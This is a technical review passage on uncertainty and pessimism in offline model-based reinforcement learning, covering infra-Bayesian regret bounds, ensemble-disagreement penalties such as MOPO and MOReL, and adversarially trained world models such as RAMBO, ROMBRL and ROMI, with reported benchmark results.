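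The most important limitation for safety is that regret bounds assume the agent can recover from its mistakes, as it can in the MDP result, where every episode starts afresh. Matolcsi gives an example where no such bound is possible. In one world, choosing X as the first move leads to permanent heaven and choosing Y leads to permanent hell. In another world the outcomes are swapped, so no policy has low regret in both. Infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to solve this problem, so an agent that has to avoid irreversible harm needs something else, such as the mentor in Cohen and Hutter's design.

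### The 2026 implementation

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent in May 2026. It handles only stateless problems, in which an action affects later rounds only through what the agent learns. The agent exactly matched a Bayesian agent in four ordinary two-armed bandits when its set contained a single distribution, as the theory requires.

In a second test, the first arm gave 1 point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process chose new probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its regret was at most 0.3 per round, while a Bayesian agent that favored the first arm could lose 0.5. The researchers assigned the Bayesian agents priors concentrated on corners of the allowed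 range, and they acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing $1. The agent correctly took only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate, and both boxes when it was less accurate. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy beforehand, so this tested its choice of policy and involved no learning.

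The most informative test is a bandit with a trap. One arm gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not a safe one, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent took the worst case over the safe and risky possibilities. The table compares the infra-Bayesian agent with a "greedy" Bayesian agent, which always picks the arm with the highest expected reward.

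| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th-percentile regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Bayesian agents that explored by Thompson sampling (acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior) did almost as badly with the wrong prior, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5%.

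The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. Always pulling the higher-paying arm then gives a regret of 960 points in a risky world, and always pulling the lower-paying arm gives a regret of 40 points in a safe one. The cautious policy has lower average regret only if the chance of a risky world is above 4%. In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the lower-paying arm on at least 99 of 100 rounds in a typical run, giving up more than half of the available reward.

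The experiment doesn't test what happens when the true world is missing, because the Bayesian agent's class always included the risky world, though with a prior that was far too low. The cautious agent averaged over the two arrangements of the arms and took the worst case over safe and risky worlds, so its caution came from ordinary max-min choice. The test didn't use averaging over credal sets, which is how infra-Bayesianism is meant to avoid excessive caution. Aryal and colleagues list continuous states, large hypothesis classes and multi-step decisions as future work, and note that their agent's regret still grows linearly with time.

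### How much a regret bound rules out

Matolcsi argues that regret bounds do little to constrain how an agent behaves in worlds its hypotheses describe poorly. In the alternating machine example, the agent might have a good action that loses no points and a bad one that loses 1 point. The policy "take the bad action as long as the flips alternate, and the good action forever after" has very low regret under every independent coin, because a random coin soon breaks the pattern, but on the real machine it takes the bad action forever.

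Using credal sets doesn't automatically rule out this policy. Suppose the agent also loses 3 points for each tails, and the class contains only hypotheses that limit the chance of tails to some range on every flip. Any such hypothesis that allows the flips to alternate also allows tails every time, which loses the agent 3 points per flip. With alternating flips, the agent would lose an average of 2.5 points per flip, 1.5 from tails and 1 from the bad action. The flawed policy's worst case is therefore no worse than a sensible policy's, so the flawed policy can satisfy a regret bound.

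Adding the hypothesis "even-numbered flips are heads" changes this. A sensible policy then loses at most 1.5 points per flip, but the flawed one loses 2.5 if Nature alternates heads and tails, so an agent with low regret can't follow the flawed policy.

The added hypothesis only has to describe part of the pattern. Matolcsi considers a sequence determined by the square-free numbers, those not divisible by any square above 1. Suppose the machine shows tails at exactly those positions, which make up about 61% of flips. No model with a finite number of states predicts this sequence, so a Bayesian agent with only such models could have a similar flaw on it. But the simple hypothesis "every fourth flip and every ninth flip is heads" is true, and it limits tails to two-thirds of the flips. Under that hypothesis, Nature can make a sensible policy lose 2 points per flip and one with the flaw lose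 about 2.8, so low regret rules out the flaw. The best argument for infra-Bayesianism is that an approximate description gives some protection against a world the agent can't model exactly.

The protection depends on having a hypothesis that accounts for most of the good things that happen. Matolcsi illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and expects the worst from everything it has no model of. If the rain stops and the agent finds a coin, no hypothesis in its class accounts for these gains. If they outweigh the pain of a burn, the regret bound no longer rules out touching the stove.

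One possible fix is to add hypotheses such as that events unrelated to the stove cause the agent an average loss of at most x. Matolcsi objects that the average needs a time frame. If the frame is a fixed number of steps, longer and longer runs of bad luck eventually refute every such hypothesis. If it is the agent's whole life, testing can take a large part of that life. For example, to check whether a stove starts turning things to gold after burning the agent for half its life, the agent would have to endure the burns.

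Defenders of infra-Bayesianism reply that a regret bound is a minimum standard. A natural learning algorithm follows the best policy for some hypothesis that still fits the evidence, so it would touch the stove only if such a hypothesis made touching it worthwhile. They add that any agent with a rich prior must sometimes explore, since it can never completely rule out a hidden benefit. An algorithm that behaves this way makes the stove example less likely in practice, but the theorems don't guarantee this behavior. Matolcsi considers the current guarantees "pretty weak" but still an improvement on classical theory, and expects that a reliable agent would need a very broad class of detailed hypotheses. Nobody has yet specified such a class for a realistic environment.

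## Whether learned uncertainty grows where models are wrong

Nobody can write by hand a class of detailed hypotheses about how a robot walks, so researchers usually train several neural networks on the same recordings and use this ensemble as the set of models. They assume that the networks will agree about situations the data cover well and disagree about the rest, so that a planner can treat disagreement as a sign that a prediction is unreliable. If this assumption fails and the networks agree on a wrong prediction, the planner trusts it. Nguyen and Wellman (2026) state the assumption explicitly in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, for a system that learns to bargain from records of past games.

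### Turning disagreement into caution

Two methods from 2020 set the pattern for later work. Both learn a policy from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try actions in the real world.

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) trains several networks that each take a state and an action and output a mean and a variance for the next state and the reward. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the recorded outcomes. The networks differ because they start from different random weights. Some systems add more variety. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), for example, trains each of five predictors on its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random from the data with replacement.

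The policy then practises on imagined experience, with the reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes u as ensemble disagreement, the spread among the networks' mean predictions. Yu and colleagues actually used the largest standard deviation that any one network predicted. In principle, that number describes randomness in the world, which more data won't remove, while disagreement reflects a lack of data.

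*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) trains four networks and measures the largest gap between any two of their predictions for a state and action. If the gap exceeds a threshold, that state and action count as unknown, and in the learned model they lead to a permanent halt state with a large negative reward at every step. The policy therefore learns to avoid uncertain regions, whereas a MOPO policy may cross one briefly if the reward outweighs the penalty.

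In simulated walking, running and hopping, MOPO scored higher than the same algorithm without the penalty on 11 of 12 datasets. On the twelfth, MOPO scored 23.7 and the version without the penalty scored 56.0.

### When the penalty gives a lower bound

MOPO comes with a proof that the penalized value can't exceed the true value, under one strong condition. Let G(s, a) be the expected value of the next state if the model chooses it, minus the expected value if the real world chooses it, with both values measured in the real world. Yu and colleagues show that

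value in the model − true value = γ × Σ G(s, a),

where the sum runs over the visits that the policy makes in the model, discounted and weighted by probability. The overestimate is therefore a total of one-step errors. Subtracting the penalties gives

penalized value = true value + Σ [ γG(s, a) − λu(s, a) ].

If λu is at least γG wherever the policy goes in the model, no term in the sum is positive, and the penalized value is a lower bound. The bound still holds if the penalty is far too large in places, but it can fail if the penalty is too small somewhere the policy can reach and exploit.

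With rewards between 0 and 1, G is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions. So it is enough for u to be at least that distance and λ to be γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, λ is 9, and an error of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.09 per step. At γ = 0.99, λ is 99, and the same error gives a penalty of 0.99, nearly the maximum reward. Yu and colleagues don't know the true error, so they tune λ by trial and acknowledge that their practical penalty has no guarantee.

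MOReL's theorem has a similar gap. It requires the model to be within a total variation distance α of the true dynamics everywhere in the known region, but a threshold on disagreement doesn't establish any particular α. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the starting conditions are known, the pessimistic value exceeds the true value by at most 2γα/(1 − γ)². With α = 0.01, this bound is 1.8 for γ = 0.9, where values run from −10 to 10. For γ = 0.99, it is 198, where values run from −100 to 100, so it rules out almost nothing.

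Taking the worst case over the networks themselves brings back the realizability assumption. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, average over the few ensemble members that predict the lowest values, with the most weight on the worst. The result is a strict lower bound only if the true dynamics are in the ensemble. They argue that this condition is easily met with good data and a large pool of networks. But a network that predicts well still only approximates the true dynamics, so the bound needs the correction for a set that narrowly misses the true model.

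### Ranking the errors

A penalty without a guarantee can still steer a policy away from the model's worst errors if it ranks them correctly. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) tested this on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. The researchers first compared each penalty with the model's actual error on data recorded from other policies.

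They then ran a harder test using policies that exploit the model. They trained policies in the model without a penalty, kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed each imagined step in the simulator to measure the model's error. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of two lists and equal 1 when the orders match.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
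|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Exploitation made the ranking much worse for HalfCheetah and hardly changed it for Hopper. (The ensemble's standard deviation combines disagreement with the noise that the networks predict.)

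Lu and colleagues also tested how well the penalties detected the largest 1% of errors. The ensemble's standard deviation had an average precision of 0.25, so roughly one flagged step in four had such an error. That is 25 times better than chance, but a planner that avoided every flagged step would mostly avoid steps without such large errors.

### Getting the size right

A lower bound also depends on the penalty's size. In November 2026, Singh's *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* tested this on RWM-U, a learned simulator of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Li, Krause and Hutter describe RWM-U in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025). A recurrent network, the trunk, tracks the robot's motion, and five small networks, the heads, each make a prediction from the trunk's output. The policy's penalty equals the spread among the heads' predictions.

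Singh ran the released model on 20 non-overlapping stretches of recorded walking. Disagreement had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the model's errors over 100 steps, the length of the imagined runs in RWM-U's training. Errors tend to grow with time, so a step counter would also rank them to some extent, but disagreement ranked them better.

The stated spread was far too small. If the errors followed a normal distribution with that spread, 68% of them would fall within one standard deviation. Only 16% did at the first step, and 4.6% over 100 steps. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 at one step, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368. A larger λ can make up for a constant factor but not for one that grows with the horizon.

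The growth matters less to MOPO's bound than it might seem because, as Singh points out, the penalty has to cover the error of each single step from wherever the policy is, not the error accumulated over 100 steps. But the spread was already too small at one step, and even multiplied by 6.6 it would be smaller than about a third of the one-step errors.

Singh attributes the shortfall to the heads' shared trunk, which contains 89% of the parameters behind each head's prediction. If the trunk has lost some information about the robot's motion, no head can recover it, and the heads can't disagree about it.

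The released code also feeds the average of the five predictions back into the trunk after each step. Suppose the heads' forecasts of the robot's position drift apart by 1 mm per step. If each head continued from its own forecast, they would be 100 mm apart after 100 steps. Averaging removes the gap after each step, so the forecasts are only 1 mm apart at step 100, though their average may be far from the robot's actual position. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

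Using separate networks also improved coverage. On four test stretches, five independently trained networks covered 60% of errors over 100 steps, compared with 46% for heads on a shared trunk. In a larger test on 20 stretches, three independent networks covered 48% and the shared-trunk ensembles 42%. The independent networks had many more parameters in total, so independence may not explain the whole gain. On the released model, rescaling the spread separately for each horizon, much as in conformal calibration, brought one-standard-deviation coverage back to 68%, but large errors were still more common than under a normal distribution. Two standard deviations covered 84% of errors over 100 steps, compared with 95% for a normal distribution.

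These numbers come from one robot, one gait and one small dataset, and nobody knows which recordings were used to train the released model. Singh also didn't train a policy, so the test didn't measure how much the undersized penalty hurts performance. A policy might still do well with it because the ranking is good, but the policy's penalized score would not be a reliable lower bound on its actual performance.

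### Far from the training data

Singh's recordings all show ordinary walking, but a planner evaluates actions that nobody has recorded. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, August 2026) compares familiar and unfamiliar actions directly, using five PreJEPA world models of a simulated cheetah. The models share a fixed vision network and differ only in the part that predicts features of future camera images. Vakalis ran the same action sequences in the models and in the simulator.

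When the actions came from a policy that performs the task, the correlation between the five models' disagreement and their errors was 0.678. When the actions were random, it was 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080), so disagreement did not detectably indicate which predictions were worse. In a follow-up, Vakalis separately made the starting situations and the actions less familiar, and disagreement became worse at ranking the errors in both cases.

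The figure of 0.027 describes only the ranking among random actions. Disagreement could still be higher for random actions in general than for familiar ones, which would help a planner stay near the data but not choose between two unfamiliar plans. Many planners have to make that choice, including the maze robot's, which starts its search from random action sequences.

An obvious solution is to add a second penalty, based on distance from the training data. Vakalis settled on such a combined score using the PreJEPA models, where it had slightly improved the ranking, and then applied it unchanged to two other kinds of world model.

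| World model | Disagreement alone | Disagreement plus distance | Distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.521 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.140 |

The repair made the ranking slightly worse both times, though disagreement alone remained useful. The whole comparison uses predictions five steps ahead in simple simulated bodies, and it measures correlations without testing whether a planner would do better or worse. It shows that a good correlation on task data doesn't guarantee a good correlation for the same model on other actions.

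In some models, disagreement can even fall as the error grows. *Biased Dreams* (2026) studied the kind of recurrent model that Dreamer uses, which predicts the future in a compressed internal state. Over a long imagined run, the internal state drifted toward regions that the training data cover well. Disagreement was low because the networks make similar predictions in those regions, even though the real environment was in a different state. The paper suggests that the drift may come from how these models compress the world. If so, better uncertainty estimates alone would not fix it.

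### Why networks are wrong together

Suppose network i makes an error of b + eᵢ, where b is common to all the networks and eᵢ is specific to network i. The difference between two predictions is eᵢ − eⱼ, so b cancels and does not affect how much the networks disagree. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 1 and b is 3, five networks will have a spread of about 1, but their average will be off by about 3. Averaging a hundred networks would nearly eliminate the individual errors, but the result would still be off by about 3.

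The networks make the same errors because they share data, inputs and usually their design. For example, if five models of the courier's north road all leave out the weather, and each is trained on its own resample of 10,000 trips, their estimates would be near 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.005. In a wet week, when the true figure is 0.2, all five would be off by about 0.4, or 80 times that standard deviation.

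Neural networks can also treat an unfamiliar situation as a familiar one. Lu and colleagues found that uncertainty penalties detected model errors better than they detected distance from the data, and that the penalties could be low even far from any recorded situation. They attribute this to the known tendency of networks to represent very different inputs in nearly the same way internally. They also see an advantage in it, because a model may have learned physics that holds outside its data, and a policy should then be free to use it. But agreement among networks looks the same whether they have generalized correctly or made the same mistake.

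A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution, and in principle its predictions would account for every setting of the weights that fits the data. Lin and colleagues note that exact inference is intractable for large networks, so people use approximations. One is Monte Carlo dropout, which makes repeated predictions with random parts of a single network switched off. Lu and colleagues report that ordinary ensembles generally outperform variational methods, another family of approximations, so calling a method Bayesian is no reason to expect better error estimates from it.

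Randomized priors, which Osband and colleagues introduced in 2018, are meant to keep the networks in an ensemble from making similar predictions where they have no data. Each member adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a trainable one. Training cancels out the random part where there are data, but elsewhere it remains and makes the members' predictions differ. This should help with gaps in the data, though Singh notes that such ensembles have also used shared trunks, which limit how far members can differ.

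Neither method removes an error that comes from the choice of models. Without the weather as an input, every member would still end up near 0.6, and so would an exact Bayesian posterior. Deliberately giving members different inputs or designs would help more, because a member that includes the weather wouldn't have the same error.

### Failures with a perfect model

MOPO and its successors raise scores on standard benchmarks, but these gains may not be evidence that their penalties catch model errors. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned world model with the simulator itself. This makes both the model error and the penalty zero, so scores should have risen, but they fell by more than 80% on five of nine datasets. The table compares MOBILE, a leading penalty method, with RAVL, the replacement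 that Sims and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

The cause is how these methods combine short imagined runs with a learned estimate of later reward. Training moves the estimated value of each state toward the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state after it. Suppose every imagined run starts from a recorded state and lasts ten steps. Some states can be reached only on the tenth step, so the run always ends before the policy can act there. Training never corrects the estimated values of these "edge-of-reach" states, but uses them to update the values of other states. If one of these estimates is too high, training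 steers the policy toward that state, and the overestimate spreads to earlier states until values grow without limit.

Sims and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a simple two-dimensional world with perfect dynamics. Correcting the values of the edge-of-reach states fixed it, although these made up only 0.4% of the states in training. On the benchmark, imagined rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain how large the estimated values grew. The imagined rewards stayed below 10, which rules them out as the cause.

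RAVL trains several value estimates and uses the lowest, so the policy gains nothing by seeking states where the estimates disagree. Penalties for disagreement between world models had the same effect by accident, because networks tend to disagree far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. Benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that disagreement catches model errors. Sims and colleagues add that learned models are already very accurate on these benchmarks and that model error remains a separate problem elsewhere.

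Worst-case planning over a set of models would not have prevented the collapse. A set containing only the true model fully satisfies the basic guarantee, but the guarantee applies only when the planner computes values correctly, and here it did not.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) build on this result in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* by simulating further ahead. At γ = 0.99, the value estimate at the end of a run keeps 95% of its weight after five steps but less than 1% after 512. Their method, NEUBAY, routinely uses runs of 64 to 512 steps. It averages over the ensemble as if it were a posterior, and uses disagreement between the models only to decide when to stop a run. Over 33 datasets it roughly matched the leading cautious methods, and it set new records on seven.

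NEUBAY does best when the recorded data are poor. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. The data cover only one of them, which pays half the time. A planner with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always plays the familiar machine, even if the other pays every time. An agent that averages over the ensemble tries the other machine for a while and keeps the better one, which is sensible as long as a bad machine costs only a few coins.

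### Planners that look for agreement

A policy penalized for ensemble disagreement gains most from outcomes that the whole ensemble overrates. High average correlations between disagreement and error do little to rule this out. If disagreement ranks the errors of 1,000 plans perfectly, and the five plans with the largest errors are then given the five lowest disagreement scores, the Spearman correlation is still 0.97. Yet a planner that prefers overrated plans with low disagreement will choose those five.

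Existing tests mostly leave out planners that are penalized for disagreement, which would favor errors on which the networks agree. Singh used recorded walking, and Vakalis used the same fixed action sequences for every model. Lu and colleagues' policies did exploit model errors, but they were trained without a penalty, so nothing in their training favored errors on which the networks agreed. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) confirms that a planner exploits a model's errors more when it searches more, but that planner does not take disagreement into account.

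MOReL comes closest to a direct test. Kidambi and colleagues trained policies inside the pessimistic model, where they could gain by finding errors the detector had missed, and compared the policies' predicted value with their real value throughout training. The predicted value never substantially exceeded the real value on any of four simulated bodies. Without the forbidden region, performance often collapsed after a few hundred rounds of improvement. This is good evidence that disagreement can withstand some optimization. However, the tasks were similar to those on which Sims and colleagues found the models highly accurate, so there may have been few shared errors to find.

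A harder test would search for plans with high predicted reward and low disagreement, run them in a simulator, and record the real error as the search grows. It would need tasks in which models are known to fail, such as grasping, where RP1's world model wrongly predicted that a missed cube would stick to the gripper. If five separately trained models all made this mistake, the disagreement penalty would be close to zero on the plans that fail.

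## World models trained as adversaries of the policy

Ensemble penalties miss errors that all the networks share, such as predicting that a missed cube will stick to the gripper. Another approach is to train the world model to expose such errors. Training first fits the model to the recordings as usual, then adjusts it to lower the policy's value while still predicting the recorded transitions well. If the recordings contain no near misses, training can make the model predict that near misses fail without making it less accurate on any recording, and the policy stops relying on them. Training one model takes much less compute than searching a set of models, but it may not find the worst case.

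### The max-min theory

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, supply the theory. Their planner has n recorded transitions and a class of models that must include the true one. It finds the model P̂ that gives the recordings the highest probability, and its ambiguity set contains every model P in the class for which

average over the data of TV(P̂, P)² ≤ ξ,

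where TV is the total variation distance between the two models' predictions. The planner then picks the max-min policy over this set.

Because the limit applies to an average over the data, a model can differ more from P̂ where data are scarce. Suppose ξ is 0.0001 and P matches P̂ for every action but one. Their predictions for that action can differ by up to 0.1 if it makes up 1% of the data, and by up to 1, the maximum, if it makes up 0.01%. The safety margin is therefore widest where data are scarcest, without anyone having to estimate the model's uncertainty.

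The floor F(π) of a policy π is its lowest value across the set of models, and the planner chooses the policy π̂ with the highest floor. If the true model is in the set, the true value of π̂ is at least F(π̂), which is at least F(π*) for any other policy π*. For example, if some policy has a true value of 8 and a floor of 7, the true value of π̂ is at least 7, however badly the other models in the set predict everything else.

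What remains is to show that F(π*) is close to the true value of π* when the data cover that policy. Uehara and Sun prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ c / (1 − γ)² × √( C × ln(c′|M| / δ) / n ),

where |M| is the number of models in the class, c and c′ are constants, and C measures how poorly the data cover π*. C is at most the largest ratio between the share of time π* spends on a state-action pair and that pair's share of the data. If π* spends half its time on an action that makes up 1% of the data, the ratio is 50, and the planner may need 50 times as many recordings as it would if they came from π* itself.

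Earlier guarantees for such general classes of models required data that covered every policy. Under this theorem, a courier with records of only the north road can expect to do about as well as the best policy that uses that road. If an untried tunnel would be better, the planner isn't guaranteed to find it.

All states share one budget, ξ, so the set isn't rectangular, and Uehara and Sun offer no practical way to find its worst model when the models are neural networks. Their more practical algorithm doesn't minimize over the set. It repeatedly samples a model from a Bayesian posterior and slightly improves the policy in that model, which gives a guarantee on average over the prior rather than in the worst case.

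### RAMBO

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, turned the max-min problem into an algorithm that alternates between improving the policy and making the model worse for it:

1. Train seven networks to predict the recorded transitions, and keep the five that do best on held-out data.
2. Start from recorded states and run the current policy in the model for two or five steps, using one of the five networks at random for each run.
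3. Update the policy 1,000 times to raise its value, using equal amounts of recorded and imagined data.
4. Update the networks 1,000 times to lower that value while still fitting the recordings.
5. Return to step 2, for 2,000 rounds in all.

Step 4 needs to know how the policy's value changes with the networks' weights. Rigter and colleagues derive this quantity, the model gradient:

∇V = E[ (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)) × ∇ log P(s′, r | s, a) ].

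Here r and s′ are the imagined reward and next state, and Q(s, a) is the expected value of taking action a in state s. The first factor is positive if the imagined outcome was better than expected and negative if it was worse. Suppose the model gives a grasp a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure, and success is worth 10 and failure 0. The expected value is 9, so a success is 1 better than expected and a failure is 9 worse. Moving the model's weights against the gradient makes success less likely and failure more likely.

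On its own, this would drive the model to predict disaster everywhere. RAMBO therefore adds the ordinary training loss, so that the networks minimize

λV − average over the data of log P(s′, r | s, a).

The second term keeps the model close to the recordings, and λ sets how much the first term counts. Suppose the grasp succeeded in 90% of its recordings and the policy always attempts it. With λ at 0.0003, RAMBO's usual setting, the prediction that minimizes this loss depends on how common grasps are in the data:

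| Grasps as a share of the recordings | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 3% | 89% |
| 0.3% | 68% |
| 0.03% | 9% |
| None | 0% |

RAMBO also rescales the value term, so its figures would differ. An exact method would adjust λ until the model just met the limit ξ. RAMBO keeps λ fixed, so nobody knows what limit a trained model meets, and the theorem's lower bound doesn't apply.

Rigter and colleagues illustrate the effect with a problem in which the recordings cover actions from −0.3 to 0.3 and the best recorded action is 0.3. An ordinary model extended the upward trend beyond that range, so the policy chose an action near 1. After 15 rounds of adversarial training, the model still fit the recordings but predicted poor results outside their range, so the policy chose about 0.3.

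Across 12 datasets of simulated locomotion, RAMBO's scores totaled 826.2, compared with 773.0 for MOReL and 413.4 for MOPO. Removing the adversarial updates lowered RAMBO's total to 694.4, but their effect varied widely between datasets. With five-step runs, the adversary raised the score on one Hopper dataset from 36.7 to 93.5 and lowered it on a Walker2D dataset from 85.0 to 62.1. On 4 of the 12 datasets, the best setting had no adversary.

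The researchers chose these settings by testing policies in the simulator. When they instead used quantities available during training, the total fell to 785.5. That lower figure is the better guide for a system that can't safely test its policies. Some of the gain may also have little to do with model error, since Sims and colleagues found that methods using short imagined runs can collapse on these tasks even with a perfect model. In six maze tasks, RAMBO scored 67.0 out of 600, compared with 378.0 for IQL, which uses no world model. Rigter and colleagues suggest that policies trained in a model may be too aggressive and run into walls.

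### Sensitivity to the weight

Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, ran RAMBO with different values of λ on nine locomotion datasets. Changing λ between 0 and 0.005 barely affected scores or value estimates. The gradient of the adversarial term exploded on two datasets at 0.05 and on seven at 0.1. When this happened, value estimates diverged to large negative numbers and performance collapsed.

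This conflicts with the large effects that Rigter and colleagues found at 0.0003. Qiao and colleagues used a different implementation and trained for 1 million steps instead of 2 million, but it isn't clear whether these changes explain the conflict. They attribute the explosions to the model gradient, which pushes the model toward regions where the estimated value drops sharply.

### ROMBRL: the policy leads and the model follows

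Alternating updates can also cycle. Suppose the courier's ambiguity set for p runs from 0.4 to 0.8. Among policies that ignore history, the coin toss then has the best floor, 2.37. If the policy favors the north road, training the model lowers p toward 0.4. South then looks better, so the policy shifts south, and the model raises p toward 0.8. A run that stops at the wrong point in this cycle could return "always south", which has a floor of only 0.95.

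*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and takes the follower's response into account. In the paper's algorithm, ROMBRL, the policy leads and the model follows. The model is trained to lower the policy's value while keeping its average KL divergence from the original fit, measured on the data, at or below ε. The algorithm raises the weight on this limit when the divergence exceeds ε and lowers the weight when the divergence is below ε.

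The policy's update includes an extra term for how the model would respond to a change in the policy. Computing it exactly would require second derivatives for every pair of weights in the model, so Chen and colleagues use an approximation whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights. By the envelope theorem, a standard result in optimization, the exact term is zero once the model has reached its constrained worst case for the current policy, so it can help only before the model gets there.

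In a comparison on one dataset, plain alternation did worst, adding a response term with a fixed weight helped slightly, and the full method did much better. But the full method also adjusts the weight automatically, which may account for much of the gain.

The theory guarantees convergence only if the model learns much faster than the policy, and only to a local equilibrium from a nearby starting point. When Chen and colleagues set both learning rates to 0.01, the score on a Hopper dataset fell to about 3.3, compared with 105.3 in the main results.

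ROMBRL was tested on 12 locomotion tasks, with random noise added to the robot's motion after training. The noise had a standard deviation of 5% of each change in the robot's state. ROMBRL had the highest score on seven tasks and the second highest on four.

| Algorithm | 12 tasks with noise | 9 tasks without noise | Same 9 tasks with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 77.7 | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | 70.7 | 95.9 | 85.3 |
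| RAMBO | 55.8 | 82.7 | 66.0 |
| EDAC | 53.7 | 93.0 | 68.3 |

ROMBRL scored about 3 points lower than MOBILE without noise and 8 points higher with noise. The other algorithms' noiseless scores come from a public code repository, so differences in training may account for part of their apparent drop under noise.

In the other three tasks, the policy had to make the pressure ratio, density or rotation of a plasma follow a target inside a tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields to produce nuclear fusion. ROMBRL's average tracking error was 47.1, compared with 68.3 for CQL, which uses no world model, and 167.6 for RAMBO. ROMBRL had the lowest error on density and rotation and the second lowest, after EDAC, on the pressure ratio. The real environment in these tests was itself a learned simulator, which researchers had trained on records from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego.

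Chen and colleagues also prove a performance bound. They say that Uehara and Sun made an error in proving a variant of their own theorem that defines the set of models by likelihood instead of total variation. Halving the new bound can take 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for Uehara and Sun's original theorem. The new bound also includes the square root of 4ε, and the main experiments set ε to 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound then exceeds 63,000 even if the data match the comparison policy perfectly. No policy can be worth more than 100, so the bound is uninformative at these settings and the evidence for ROMBRL is experimental.

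### ROMI: pessimism without the model gradient

Qiao and colleagues' own method, ROMI, sets a target for how pessimistic the world model should be. For each recorded next state, it samples ten states within a distance ξ and uses the lowest estimated value among them as the target. A second network gives each recording a weight between 0.5 and 2, and the world model trains on the weighted recordings. Training adjusts the weights to move the values of the model's predictions toward the targets.

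On two datasets, ROMI trained without exploding gradients for every ξ from 0.01 to 10. Over the 12 locomotion datasets, it scored 953.5, while RAMBO scored 804.1 in the same tests. In the six mazes, ROMI scored 186.5 and RAMBO 94.6. ROMI took up to a third longer to train. Qiao and colleagues chose ξ separately for each dataset based on performance, so these results don't show how well someone could set it without testing the policies.

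ROMI is stable partly because it limits what the adversary can do. For example, if the model is a simple table of probabilities and a grasp succeeded in 90% of its recordings, giving every success a weight of 0.5 and every failure a weight of 2 lowers the predicted chance of success to 69%, the lowest the allowed weights can produce. If the grasp never failed in the recordings, reweighting can't introduce a failure.

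ROMI can also set its target too high. If 1% of the nearby states are disastrous, ten random samples miss all of them 90% of the time. Taking 30 samples barely changed the benchmark scores, but good scores don't prove that the sampling found the minimum.

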